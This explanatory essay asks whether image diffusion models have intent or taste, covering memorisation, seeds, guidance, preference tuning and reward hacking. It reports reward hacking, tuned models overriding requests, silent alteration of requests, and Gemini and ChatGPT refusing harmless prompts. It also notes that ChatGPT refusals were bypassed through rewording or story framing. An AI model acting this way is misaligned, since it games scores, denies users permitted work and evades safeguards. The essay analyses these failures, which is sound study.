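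In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) found the same effects of dataset and network size on small pictures of everyday objects. They consider it largely settled that large models mostly don't copy because their training sets are so big that developers stop training long before copying would begin. They acknowledge that some of their findings may not carry over to larger models. They also found that standard quality scores hardly differ between a model that makes new pictures and one that makes copies, so a developer who watches only those scores could miss when a model starts copying.

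Repetition in the training set is another cause. *TACO* (2026) explains that repeated pictures carry more weight in training, and that a very specific caption can tie a picture closely to the words that retrieve it. In the one-pixel example, if the training set contains ten copies of −1 and one of +1, the noisy value 0.5 at σ = 1 leads to an estimate of about −0.57, which is now on the black side even though the frame is nearer to white.

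Fine-tuning on a small collection can also cause copying. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence that copying increases with the capacity of the added weights in one popular method, which trains a small set of them. Both works distinguish copies of a whole picture from copies of one part, which are harder to detect. A picture that matches no single training image may therefore still contain a copied region and be only partly new.

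### The random seed

Four compositions made from one prompt differ because each began from different static, though a user may feel that the system has tried out four ideas. A random number generator produces the static, starting from a number called the seed. In a deterministic sampler, all later steps follow from the static by fixed arithmetic, so the same model with the same seed, prompt and settings gives the same picture, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. Some samplers add fresh noise at each step, but that noise also comes from a random number generator, and fixing its seed normally makes the picture repeatable.

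In the one-pixel example, a deterministic sampler with the ideal denoiser turns any starting value above zero into white and any value below zero into black. The program picks that starting value at random, so the colour is settled before the denoiser runs. Kamb and Ganguli could compare their predictions with trained networks picture by picture only because, with a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines which picture a given denoiser produces.

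A model's defaults come from its weights, not from the seed. In the pictures of success that De Rosa Palmini and colleagues collected, the models' weights determined roughly how many showed a man at an office desk, and the seeds determined which ones. Anyone looking for something like a preference in an image generator should therefore look at what stays the same across many seeds, because the most striking feature of a single picture may come from its seed.

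Randomness doesn't rule out intent either. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants still intends to have dinner. But the coin toss explains why she ate noodles instead of pizza, so that one dinner isn't evidence that she prefers noodles.

### Inferring intent from novelty

A picture that wasn't copied wasn't necessarily intended, because novelty is easy to produce without intent. Nearly every thorough shuffle puts a pack of cards in an order no pack has been in before. Marion and Wu distinguish novelty, the absence of copying, from fidelity, how well the pictures match the kind of thing the model learned from. By their definitions, pure static has perfect novelty and no fidelity.

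Pictures that are both new and sensible are poor evidence that a small convolutional network has intentions, because one would expect it to produce them whether or not it had any. The combination makes a better argument for intentions than either quality alone, since shuffling cards can produce a new order but doesn't form a portrait. But the patch equations also produce new pictures that closely match those of trained networks, including many recognisable digits and clothes, and nothing in those equations represents a digit or a shirt as something to bring about.

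The three-legged trousers are as original as anything else the networks produced, and probably more so, since such trousers are rare. People tend to call a new image creative if it gives them what they want from a picture of trousers and an error if it doesn't, but the same procedure produced both kinds.

### Inferring the absence of intent from mechanism

The opposite inference, that a picture explained by equations was not intended, would also rule out intention in people. A painter's brain is a physical mechanism too, and if neuroscientists one day predicted her brushstrokes from her neural activity, she would still have meant to paint her sister. Quanta Magazine's description of the models' "so-called creativity" as an inevitable consequence of their architecture could encourage this inference, but Kamb and Ganguli make no claim about intent.

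A painter's intentions don't depend on the fact that nobody has such equations for a brain. If they did, the painter would stop having intentions once neuroscientists found the equations. The chess program from earlier is a simpler example, since it has a goal even though its programmers can explain every move.

A full account of the chess program has to include the board, the possible replies and checkmate. The account of the small convolutional networks includes patches, distances and a shrinking window, but not a description of the finished picture. That account predicts most of what the networks produce, so it leaves little for a goal to explain. The content of the account, rather than the mere existence of a mechanism, is a good reason to doubt that these networks have intentions.

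The ideal denoiser gives a similar result. It corrects the frame at every step, but unlike the chess program, it doesn't search for another route to the original outcome after a disruption. Suppose someone changes the noisy value from 0.5 to −0.5 halfway through. The estimate flips from 0.46 to −0.46, and the process continues to black as readily as it would have gone to white, because the denoiser recomputes its estimate from whatever the frame now contains.

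These findings don't settle the question for large models, because the patch theory explains attention-based networks less well and tends to miss what turns a loose arrangement of patches into one coherent object. If an image model does represent a whole scene and steer towards it, we would expect its images to differ from the theory's predictions in this coherence. Ben Hoover, a machine learning researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Quanta Magazine that human and AI creativity "may not be so different", because both assemble things from earlier experience. Yet he lists desire among the things people draw on, while for AI he lists what the system has seen and "what it's asked to do".

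## How training on human preferences gives a model a taste

Ordinary diffusion training rewards a denoiser only for accurate estimates, so a dull photograph counts as much as a striking one. Preference tuning favours some images over others across many kinds of prompt, so an image model is more likely to acquire a value during this tuning than at any other stage of training.

The taste passes from people's choices to a reward model and then to the image model. It can change at each step, so the finished model's taste may differ from that of the people who made the choices.

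### From choices to a score

Much of this work relies on a few collections of human choices, and Mannering and colleagues compare the instructions given to the people choosing. Pick-a-Pic showed users two pictures and told them to "Click the image you personally prefer." Its creators trained the reward model PickScore on the clicks. People ranking pictures for ImageReward were told to consider match with the text, fidelity and harmlessness. Those choosing for the Human Preference Score (HPS) series were asked to judge by a mixture of personal taste, picture quality and match with the text.

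The preferences used to train a reward model can come from a small group of people. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) lists 798,000 choices from only 57 people for the second HPS dataset, compared with more than a million choices from about 5,000 people for the second version of Pick-a-Pic.

A reward model takes a prompt and a picture and returns a single number, *r*. To learn from choices, it needs a rule that connects these numbers to what people pick. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry formula:

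P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If images A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will split evenly between them. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that 73% of people will choose A, and if A scores 2 points higher, 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

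The formula gives everyone the same ranking. If half the raters love hard shadows and the other half hate them, the best fit gives hard shadows no effect on the score, just as it would if nobody cared about shadows. Maerten and colleagues collected ratings from about 200 people, 15 for each picture, and looked at pairs on which people disagreed. A single score for everyone can do no better than chance on such pairs. A model that was also given information about each rater predicted 61% of these choices correctly for people in its training data and 55% for new people. A reward model therefore averages away some real differences in taste, though even the personalised model missed most of them.

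Raters may also give little weight to what the prompt asked for. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of pictures on six qualities and then overall. Their overall choices correlated strongly with which picture they found more beautiful, but only weakly with which one contained the requested objects. The second correlation may be weak partly because both pictures often contained them. Still, choices like these provide little signal for training a reward model to penalise a beautiful picture that leaves something out.

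Developers now try to correct for this. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a Bradley–Terry model trained on about 5 million Arena leaderboard votes on pictures from more than 100 generators. That model doesn't explicitly check whether a picture follows the prompt, so the developers add one score that rewards requested content and another that penalises unwanted additions.

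### From the score to the pictures

An image model that chased the score without restraint could end up drawing the same high-scoring picture again and again. One common remedy is to charge it for moving away from the original model. Let *p*_ref(*x*) be the probability that the original model draws picture *x* for a given prompt, and *p*(*x*) the probability that the tuned model does. Training then tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

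average of *r*(*x*) − β *D*(*p* ‖ *p*_ref)

The average is over pictures the tuned model draws. The divergence *D*(*p* ‖ *p*_ref) is the average of log(*p*(*x*) / *p*_ref(*x*)) over the same pictures. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they separate, and β sets the price of separating. The best possible tuned model is

*p*\*(*x*) = *p*_ref(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for *r*(*x*), which gives β log(*p*\*(*x*) / *p*_ref(*x*)) + β log *Z*, and put the result into the training quantity. It becomes β log *Z* − β *D*(*p* ‖ *p*\*). The first term doesn't depend on the tuned model, and a divergence can't be negative, so the quantity is largest when *p* equals *p*\*.

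Suppose the original model draws only two pictures, A and B, for some prompt, and draws them equally often. A's reward is higher by 1. With β at 0.5, tuning multiplies A's odds by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, so the tuned model draws A about 88% of the time.

| β | A's odds multiplied by | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 98% | 2% |
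| 0.1 | 22,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 1 means that 73% of raters chose A and 27% chose B. The tuned model reproduces that split only when β is 1. At lower values, it exaggerates the raters' preference and can produce A almost every time. An engineer sets β, often by trying several values and looking at the results.

The same arithmetic shows how a tuned model can override a request without misreading it. Suppose a user asks for a plain face, and the original model draws a plain one 90% of the time and an attractive one 10%. Suppose also that the reward model scores attractive faces higher by 1 regardless of the request. With β at 0.5, the share of attractive faces rises from 10% to 45%, and with β at 0.25 it rises to 86%. The prompt still affects the result through *p*_ref, but the reward outweighs it. In this ideal formula, tuning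 can't add a picture that the original model would never draw, because the reward only multiplies the picture's original probability, which is zero.

Real training only approximates this solution, and some methods leave out the β term. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes one alternative, early stopping, in which developers halt training before the pictures deteriorate.

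### Training through the denoising steps

A diffusion model makes a picture in many steps, but the reward model scores only the finished one. In their influential paper *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kevin Black and colleagues addressed this by treating generation as a game in which the player makes many moves and learns the score at the end. The position consists of the prompt, the step number and the noisy picture, and each move produces a slightly cleaner picture.

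The probability of a finished picture is too hard to compute exactly, because a model could reach it by countless routes. A single step is much easier. As *VGGRPO* (2026) explains, if each step adds a little noise from a bell curve, the program can calculate exactly how probable that step was. It can then adjust the weights in this direction, as written out in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025):

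average of Σ ∇ log *p*(*x*ₜ₋₁ | *x*ₜ, *c*) × *r*(*x*₀, *c*)

Here *c* is the prompt, *x*ₜ is the noisy picture with *t* steps to go, and *x*₀ is the finished picture. The symbol ∇ means the change in the weights that would most increase what follows it, and the sum runs over the steps. The program draws a batch of pictures and makes the steps behind high-scoring ones more probable. It multiplies the term for every step by the same final score, so training doesn't require identifying which step made the face attractive or how the reward model calculated the score.

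A newer method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model draw several pictures for one prompt and compares each picture's score with the group's average. If four pictures score 5, 6, 7 and 10, the average is 7. Training then makes the steps that produced the 10 more likely and those that produced the 5 and 6 less likely.

Researchers who use these methods often call the denoiser an agent. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024), for example, describes an agent that moves from a noisy picture to a cleaner one through "denoising actions". In reinforcement learning, an agent is whatever selects the next action, so calling the denoiser an agent is not evidence that it has goals of its own.

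### Higher scores and worse pictures

An image model can find pictures for which the reward model's prediction is wrong. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* defines reward hacking as scores rising while people judge the pictures to be worse or to contain undesirable patterns.

Maerten and colleagues had a language model propose 20 rewordings of a prompt. An image generator drew a picture from each, and a reward model picked the best as the starting point for the next round, for up to five rounds. People then chose between pairs of finished pictures without knowing which method had produced each one, making 7,650 comparisons over 18 prompts. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, a scale also used in chess, with higher ratings for the pictures people preferred.

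| Picture | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Optimised for the viewer's own taste | 1065 |
| Optimised for another person's taste | 1038 |
| Original, not optimised | 1016 |
| Optimised for HPSv3 | 959 |
| Optimised for Q-Align, another quality score | 922 |

On this scale, the gap between the original and the HPSv3 version means people would choose the original about 58% of the time. The pictures optimised for general scores had drifted towards an oversaturated "AI look". The two best results came from the researchers' own reward model, so an independent test would be useful. The experiment shows that pictures can score higher on HPSv3 while people like them less, but because it changed the prompts and not the image model's weights, it doesn't show how strongly ordinary tuning has this effect.

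Some errors are common to many reward models. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that widely used scores for beauty, human preference and match with the text all failed to penalise structural faults in images, and that models trained on these scores kept producing such faults. The developers who used the Arena votes added a separate penalty for the kinds of reward hacking they had observed, so people still had to notice the problem first.

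Reward hacking makes it hard to describe a tuned model as wanting to please people. A painter who wanted to please her clients would use less orange once they complained about it. An image model in training receives only the score, so if more orange raises the score, training makes orange more probable even if people dislike it.

### The pull of attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues traced one preference from human raters to finished pictures. They had 47 participants rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, though half were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by their own "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated how attractive each face was.

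The researchers then looked only at the two real photographs in each set. Neither had any generation errors, so a preference between them could hardly reflect better image generation. Under both instructions, participants still tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. The tendency was stronger among those who had ranked by aesthetic preference, so how developers word a question can change the taste that the answers reflect. One weakness is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced their ratings.

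To see how this could affect a leaderboard, the researchers ran 10,000 simulated Elo tournaments using the participants' choices. When less attractive real faces competed with more attractive generated ones, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, enough to win roughly two comparisons in three. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by about 12 points, though the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. The researchers chose these match-ups to expose a weakness and don't claim to have measured how distorted any existing leaderboard is. But a developer who wants a high rank has a reason to make faces prettier, even if nobody at the company cares about beauty.

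The next experiment tested the reward models on 100 photographs of faces. Software altered 40 features one at a time, producing 16,000 pictures. The feature labelled "attractive" had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five preference models: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). It came fourth in ImageReward, at 0.30, whose instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. CLIP, the network that several of these models were built from, showed no such preference, which suggests that the preference training added it. The editing software may have changed other things along with attractiveness, but HPSv3 also gave attractive faces higher scores in two sets of unedited photographs, with a correlation of 0.35 in both.

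Mannering and colleagues then tuned two image models on reward scores. As training went on, the faces became more attractive on average, younger, and more often female. The experiment in which requests for unattractive faces returned attractive ones used a different method, ReNO, which does not change the image model's weights. ReNO generates a picture, gets its score from a reward model, adjusts the random noise the picture started from to raise the score, and repeats.

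The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face" throughout. After 20 rounds with the reward model HPSv2.1, the average attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another network estimated these values, and it agreed with human labels on only 81% of test photographs, but that error rate can't plausibly explain such a large rise. SDXL-Turbo's average started at 0.49, so it had followed the prompt less well than PixArt-α even before the reward model was involved, and it rose to 0.69.

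### Requests for blurred and bleak pictures

The problem extends beyond faces. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) started with 300 ordinary captions in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, a version of their position paper on deliberately flawed pictures. A language model rewrote each caption to request two to four flaws, such as clashing colours or blur. Each image model then drew one picture from the original caption and one from the rewrite.

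The table gives average HPSv3 scores for some of the models. The researchers scored both pictures against the ordinary caption, so a score that stays high in the second column suggests the model kept the picture conventionally pretty when the prompt asked for something else.

| Image model | Ordinary caption | Flaws requested | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux: Flux Dev tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
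| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| The same, tuned to follow instructions | 11.5 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

DanceFlux did worst. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the flawed prompt matched that prompt no better than its picture for the ordinary caption did. Its training had included a CLIP score to encourage a match with the text, so including such a score isn't enough to ensure one. Another language model judged the matches, and it agreed with human raters about 85% of the time in a small check on 40 pictures.

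Two results complicate the pattern and suggest that not every form of preference tuning is equally to blame. Playground, a version of Stable Diffusion XL tuned for beauty, dropped slightly more than the original (4.2 against 4.0), though its flawed pictures still scored higher than the original's. Flux Krea, which a company tuned to its own team's taste, followed the flawed prompts better than any other Flux model. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because it started from a less tuned version, or because its tuning didn't aim at a general average.

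The researchers also gave reward models the flawed prompt with both pictures and checked which picture scored higher. HPSv3 scored the better match higher in only 38% of pairs, and HPSv2.1 in 57%. CLIP and a similar network called BLIP, neither of which has any preference training, did so in 91% and 97%. Those high figures are less impressive than they look, because the flawed picture was the right answer in most pairs and a network could do well by always choosing it. But since HPSv3 usually gave the higher score to the picture that ignored the request, tuning an image model on that score would push it to ignore such requests too.

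Famous paintings also scored low. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, although the prompt for the Matisse named its style, Fauvism. By comparison, pictures that Nano Banana made from ordinary captions averaged 12.1. Reward models train mostly on photographs and AI-generated pictures, so part of the difference may come from how few paintings they train on. Guo and colleagues accept this but argue that a low score discourages such styles whatever its cause.

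### Whose preference it is

These results could mean that the tuned model has acquired a preference of its own, which competes with the user's. They could also mean that the model reflects an average of raters' choices, which developers have imposed on everyone.

Comparing models with the same starting point strongly supports the second reading's account of where the taste came from. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore made its pictures much prettier even when that went against the user's request, but tuning it to follow instructions did not. Developers chose the score, and before that someone chose the raters and the wording of their task. Mannering and colleagues also showed that part of the taste is easy to remove from a score, so a developer who knows about this bias and leaves it in is choosing to keep it. They subtracted the estimated effect of attractiveness from HPSv3,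 which cut the score's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09 on pictures from one generator.

Guo and colleagues go further and call the resulting values developer-centred. They argue that tuning can put a company's reputation, legal position or marketing ahead of the user's interests, and that it replaces actual users with an imaginary average person. They also warn of "reversed alignment", in which people adapt to the system's standards instead of the system adapting to theirs. Their experiments are good evidence that tuning can override requests, but they can't show why a company tuned its model, since a firm that sincerely wanted to please its customers might train on the same votes.

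"Average" also isn't quite the right word for the model's taste. The votes may come from a few dozen people, a low β exaggerates their majority view, and reward hacking adds features that hardly anyone liked. As a result, developers can give the model a taste that neither they nor their raters have.

There is a good case for some of this tuning, because it saves users from having to specify what most of them want. Someone who types "a dog in a park" probably wants the dog in focus, and would find it tiresome to have to ask. Guo and colleagues answer that this convenience shouldn't make things worse for users with unusual requests, and point out that Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image produce both polished and deliberately flawed pictures. Their answer is convincing against tuning that overrides the prompt, but much less so against tuning that only sets defaults. A model can draw a sharp dog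 when the prompt doesn't mention focus and a blurred one when the user asks for blur.

The taste is hard to override, which supports the first reading. A single word in the prompt nearly always changed the gender of the people Stable Diffusion drew, whereas DanceFlux often made pretty pictures despite detailed instructions to the contrary. The taste also affects lighting, colour, mood and faces. This is roughly what one would expect of a value, a standard that applies in many situations and resists pressure.

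But the formula for tuning could also describe a loaded die. It multiplies the probability of each picture by a factor that comes from the reward model, which is normally absent when the tuned model generates a picture. A better test would be to disturb a half-made portrait, such as by giving it a crooked nose, and compare what the original and tuned models do next. If the tuned model straightened the nose much more often, and did so in different ways after different disturbances, that would suggest that it uses an internal standard. If it continued with the crooked nose, its taste would look more like a set of altered odds.

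ReNO comes closer to having a goal, because it still uses the reward model while it draws. It scores each picture and adjusts the starting static to get a better one, much as the chess program looks for a better move. But the standard comes from a separate network that the researchers attached, and without that network PixArt-α drew the unattractive face described in the prompt.

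## How prompts, hidden instructions and planning set the purpose of a picture

PixArt-α, used without a reward model, followed six words from a user when it drew an unattractive face. A prompt is the most direct way for a person to set a picture's purpose. In many products, the model also receives text written by other people, and some newer products write their own plan before drawing.

### How a prompt steers the denoising

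During training, the program hides the caption for a small share of the pictures, so the same denoiser learns to make estimates with a caption and without one. Most diffusion models then use both kinds of estimate to generate a picture, in a method called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the program runs the denoiser once without the prompt and once with it, and combines the results:

ε̂_guided = ε̂(*y*, σ) + *s* × (ε̂(*y*, σ, *c*) − ε̂(*y*, σ))

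As before, *y* is the noisy picture, σ is the noise level and ε̂ is the estimated noise. *c* is the prompt, converted to numbers by the text encoder. The part in brackets is the difference the prompt makes, and the guidance scale *s* multiplies it. At a scale of 0, the prompt has no effect. At 1, the result is the denoiser's ordinary estimate for the prompt, and above 1, the result moves beyond that estimate in the prompt's direction.

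The one-pixel example shows what this can do. Suppose half the training pictures are black (−1) and half are white (+1), and that the caption "bright" goes with three white pictures for every black one. The noisy value is 0, exactly in the middle. Without a prompt the best estimate of the clean picture is 0, and with the prompt "bright" it is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The guidance formula works the same way on clean pictures as on noise, so the scale gives these results:

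| Guidance scale *s* | Estimate for "bright" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 7.5 | 3.75 |

Early versions of Stable Diffusion normally used a scale of about 7.5. In the example, that scale gives a value far brighter than white, which no training picture contains. Real programs clip or rescale such values, but very high scales still tend to produce harsh contrast and oversaturated colours.

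High scales also reduce variety. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two estimates points towards pictures that make the prompt easier to guess. For "a doctor", that means a white coat and a stethoscope, because these set doctors apart from everyone else. Doctors in jumpers may be common in the training pictures but rare in the output. Guidance can therefore exaggerate a default, much as a low β exaggerates what raters like. At low scales, the pictures vary more but are more likely to leave out something the user asked for.

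Guidance lets the prompt influence every step by comparing two estimates of the noise. It doesn't check the picture against the request, so no step would count the apples if a user asked for five and the picture was forming with four.

### What a short prompt leaves open

Take the prompt "a woman reading in a kitchen". It settles very little of the picture, and several parts of a product can supply the rest:

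| Detail | Where it usually comes from |
|---|---|
| A woman, reading, a kitchen | The user's prompt |
| Her likely age and looks, how tidy the kitchen is | The model's weights, after training and any preference tuning |
| Which of the likely women appears | The seed |
| Extra wording such as "warm morning light" | Software that rewrites the prompt |
| Her resemblance to a woman in an earlier picture | The conversation so far |
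| The shape of the frame | The product's settings |

Google tells developers in *Nano Banana image generation* that a more specific prompt gives them more control. Its template for a realistic photograph has blanks for the type of shot, the subject, the setting, the light, the camera angle and the lens. A prompt for a woman in a kitchen would fill two of these, the subject and the setting.

Even the visible prompt may not be entirely the user's. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes templates for formats such as posters, and an option to share the prompt behind a picture so that others can reuse it. Someone who makes a portrait from a shared prompt may be following a stranger's idea of how it should look.

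### Rewriting, instructions and filters

Layers that users don't see can change or stop a request. One is the prompt-rewriting software that Urman and colleagues studied. Companies can also write system instructions, standing directions that their software places before the user's words. These might tell a language model to add detail to short requests or decline certain subjects.

Filters can block a prompt or a finished picture. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), one filter in ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a model that the company trained to reason about its content policies.

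According to OpenAI, the product's thinking mode has learned to turn requests for forbidden pictures into safe ones, so it sometimes changes a request in a way that is less visible than blocking it. OpenAI tested the product with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and an automated grader judged the results before any filtering. In the ordinary mode, 22.0% of the pictures broke the rules, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode over repeated runs of the same prompts. OpenAI attributes the difference to the thinking model's training. After filtering, the two modes were almost equally safe, at 99.1% and 99.2%.

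These prompts were deliberately hostile, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. But they do show a product drawing something other than what the user requested, because its developer trained it to. Unlike a user who gets a refusal, one who gets an altered picture may not know that the company's rules overrode the request.

For the later Images 2.5, the outcome depended heavily on the subject. OpenAI reports that for one of the two Images 2.5 models, 89.1% of prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual pictures ended in a block, compared with 9.2% of political ones. Most of the political prompts led to a picture the grader rated safe. OpenAI doesn't report how many of those pictures involved a change to the request.

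OpenAI also trained the monitor for Images 2.5 to reason about "prompt intent", meaning what the user is trying to do. A system can estimate a person's intent without sharing it or having any intent of its own.

### Google's Gemini in February 2024

The best-known conflict between a user's request and a company's hidden aim involved Google's Gemini chatbot. In early February 2024, Google let Gemini draw people, using an image model called Imagen 2. Users who asked for Nazi soldiers and Vikings received pictures of Black ones. Gizmodo (2024) also reported that Gemini appeared to refuse to draw white people, which some users considered racist. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people within about three weeks of the launch.

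Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had wanted the feature to work for users all over the world. He argued that someone who asks for football players probably wants to see people of more than one ethnicity, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." He also wrote that the refusals occurred because the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless prompts as sensitive.

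Raghavan doesn't specify which part of the product Google had tuned. "Tuned" could mean further training of a model's weights, or instructions that add words such as "diverse" to a prompt. This matters to whether Gemini had a value, since a standard in the weights belongs more closely to the model than an instruction that an engineer can delete.

In either case, the purpose was Google's. The company had decided in advance that pictures of people should show variety, and it could state why. This was a sensible aim, since image models guided only by their training data draw a narrow range of people. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, accepted responsibility in a note to staff and promised new product guidelines and launch procedures, according to Michigan Public (2024). Nothing in these accounts requires us to assume that Gemini itself wanted variety.

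A purpose can produce results that its owner would reject. If a gardener sets a sprinkler to run at six every evening, it will run even during a thunderstorm. The gardener doesn't want to water a wet lawn, but the only purpose involved is still the gardener's, carried out through a schedule too crude to account for the weather. Similarly, Gemini's pictures of Black Nazis expressed Google's purpose, even though Google plainly didn't want them.

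### Political leanings and refusals in ChatGPT

Gemini's mistakes were easy to see. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) looked for subtler ones in ChatGPT, using three tests on themes from an American political survey.

First, they had GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, answer the survey 200 times as an average American. They compared its answers to 19 questions, scored from 0 to 1, with those of real people. Where left-wing Americans' average answer was 0.1 higher, the real national average tended to be about 0.045 higher, and GPT-4's imitation of it about 0.075 higher. Neither had much relation to right-wing Americans' answers. The real average American therefore leaned left on these questions, and GPT-4's version leaned further left.

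The next test used software to compare the meaning of short essays on 19 themes, with 20 each from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 themes, closer to the right-wing ones on four (including American military supremacy) and equally close to both on two.

For the third test, ChatGPT wrote one prompt per theme from each perspective, and the image model DALL-E 3 drew a picture from each prompt. GPT-4 compared the pictures, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro separately compared the prompts. In all three sets of scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, the general version was closer to the left-wing version than to the right-wing one, by 24 to 27 points on average. For the size of government, the general and left-wing pictures were colourful and showed a government in harmony with its people, while the right-wing picture was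 a sombre black-and-white scene of poverty.

That last picture shows a weakness in the method. The general picture may resemble the left-wing one because ChatGPT leans left by default or because it caricatures the right more harshly, and a similarity score can't distinguish between these explanations. The sample was also small, with one picture for each theme and perspective, and the judges were AI models that may have leanings of their own. The pictures date from January and February 2024, so they can't show how today's products behave.

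ChatGPT declined to draw a right-wing perspective on racial equality, racial disparities and transgender acceptance, saying that the pictures could "propagate stereotypes, misinformation, or bias", but it declined no left-wing request. It complied when the researchers asked instead for a "moderate right-wing perspective", or for a story about a researcher who requests the original picture. Motoki and colleagues found nothing apparently offensive in the results. The description for racial equality, for instance, included a flag, a bald eagle and a diverse group in debate.

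DALL-E 3 drew these scenes once the wording changed, so the obstacle was probably in the language model or a text filter rather than the image model. That it was easy to get past is also some evidence against a firmly held value. Someone who objected to a picture on principle would be unlikely to draw it just because the request came inside a story, though people do allow more in fiction.

The study can't establish whether anyone at OpenAI wanted this asymmetry. A general rule against stereotypes, written with no party in mind, could produce it if the model associates right-wing views on race with stereotypes. In that case, the political slant would come from how the model applied the company's rule.

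### Products that plan and check

In 2025, OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, a language model that also handles pictures, so ChatGPT no longer has to pass a written prompt to a separate image model. According to OpenAI's announcement (*Jetzt neu* in the German version), the model learned from images and text together. When it makes a picture, it can use its general knowledge, the conversation and pictures the user uploads.

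OpenAI discloses less about how the drawing works. One sample picture shows a whiteboard diagram of a language-model network feeding a diffusion model, but the diagram's wording comes from the picture's prompt, and OpenAI doesn't present it as a description of GPT-4o. Many samples carry labels such as "Best of 8", which suggests that someone chose the best of several attempts and that the samples' quality partly reflects that person's judgement.

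ChatGPT Images 2.0 followed in April 2026. OpenAI described it as its first image model with thinking capabilities, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026). "Thinking" is the industry's word for intermediate work, mostly text, that a model produces before its final answer. In this mode, the product can keep the same characters and objects across up to eight pictures. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) reports that it can also double-check its output, but OpenAI's system card doesn't explain how.

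Google says its Gemini 3 image models, sold as Nano Banana, run a thinking stage by default, and developers who use its programming interface can't turn this off. During this stage, a model makes up to two interim images "to test composition and logic", and the user receives the last image from the stage. Developers can see the interim images and a summary of the thoughts. On Nano Banana 2, they can set the amount of thinking to minimal or high. The default is minimal, so a typical request may involve little planning. A later version of Google's *Nano Banana image generation* recommends Nano Banana 2.1 for new projects.

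Suppose a user asks such a product for a poster of the eight phases of the moon. A plan might list the phases in order and put the full moon in the centre. If the first draft has only seven moons, the model can compare it with the list, find the missing phase and draw the poster again. A denoiser with guidance has no such list and doesn't make a second attempt.

This meets the earlier definition of a goal only if the plan controls the picture. In that case it works much like the chess program, with the list in place of checkmate. A model could write a sensible plan and then draw much the same picture it would have drawn without one, and neither company has published how often a check changes the result.

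To test this, researchers could remove a moon from the draft without changing the plan and see whether the next draft restores it. They could also change the plan to six moons while the user's prompt still asks for eight. If the next draft had six, the plan would be controlling the picture. If it had eight, the model might be ignoring the plan, or it might have checked the plan against the prompt and corrected it, which would be a more impressive kind of correction.

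### Whose goal the plan contains

The eight moons were the user's idea, and in making the poster as a whole the product carries out the user's goal, but it may still have goals itself. A caterer who makes soup for a client's wedding is carrying out the client's goal, and she still intends to make soup. She also forms smaller intentions that the client never considered, such as roasting the tomatoes first.

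A plan can contain similar details, such as the full moon in the centre, which nobody asked for. If the model keeps correcting its drafts until the moon is there, the system has an intent in the limited sense defined at the start. The caterer, however, also has her own reasons to take the job, such as money or pride in her cooking. The known reasons for the moon's position all come from the user's request and from the people who trained the model to fulfil requests well.

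Conflicts between standards are more informative. OpenAI's thinking model changes some forbidden requests into permitted ones, so it applies a standard across many requests even when the user wants something else, which is one mark of a value. OpenAI wrote that standard and trained the model on it. A person trained to follow a rule may come to believe in it or may only follow it, and the published tests of blocked and altered pictures can't show which is true of the model.

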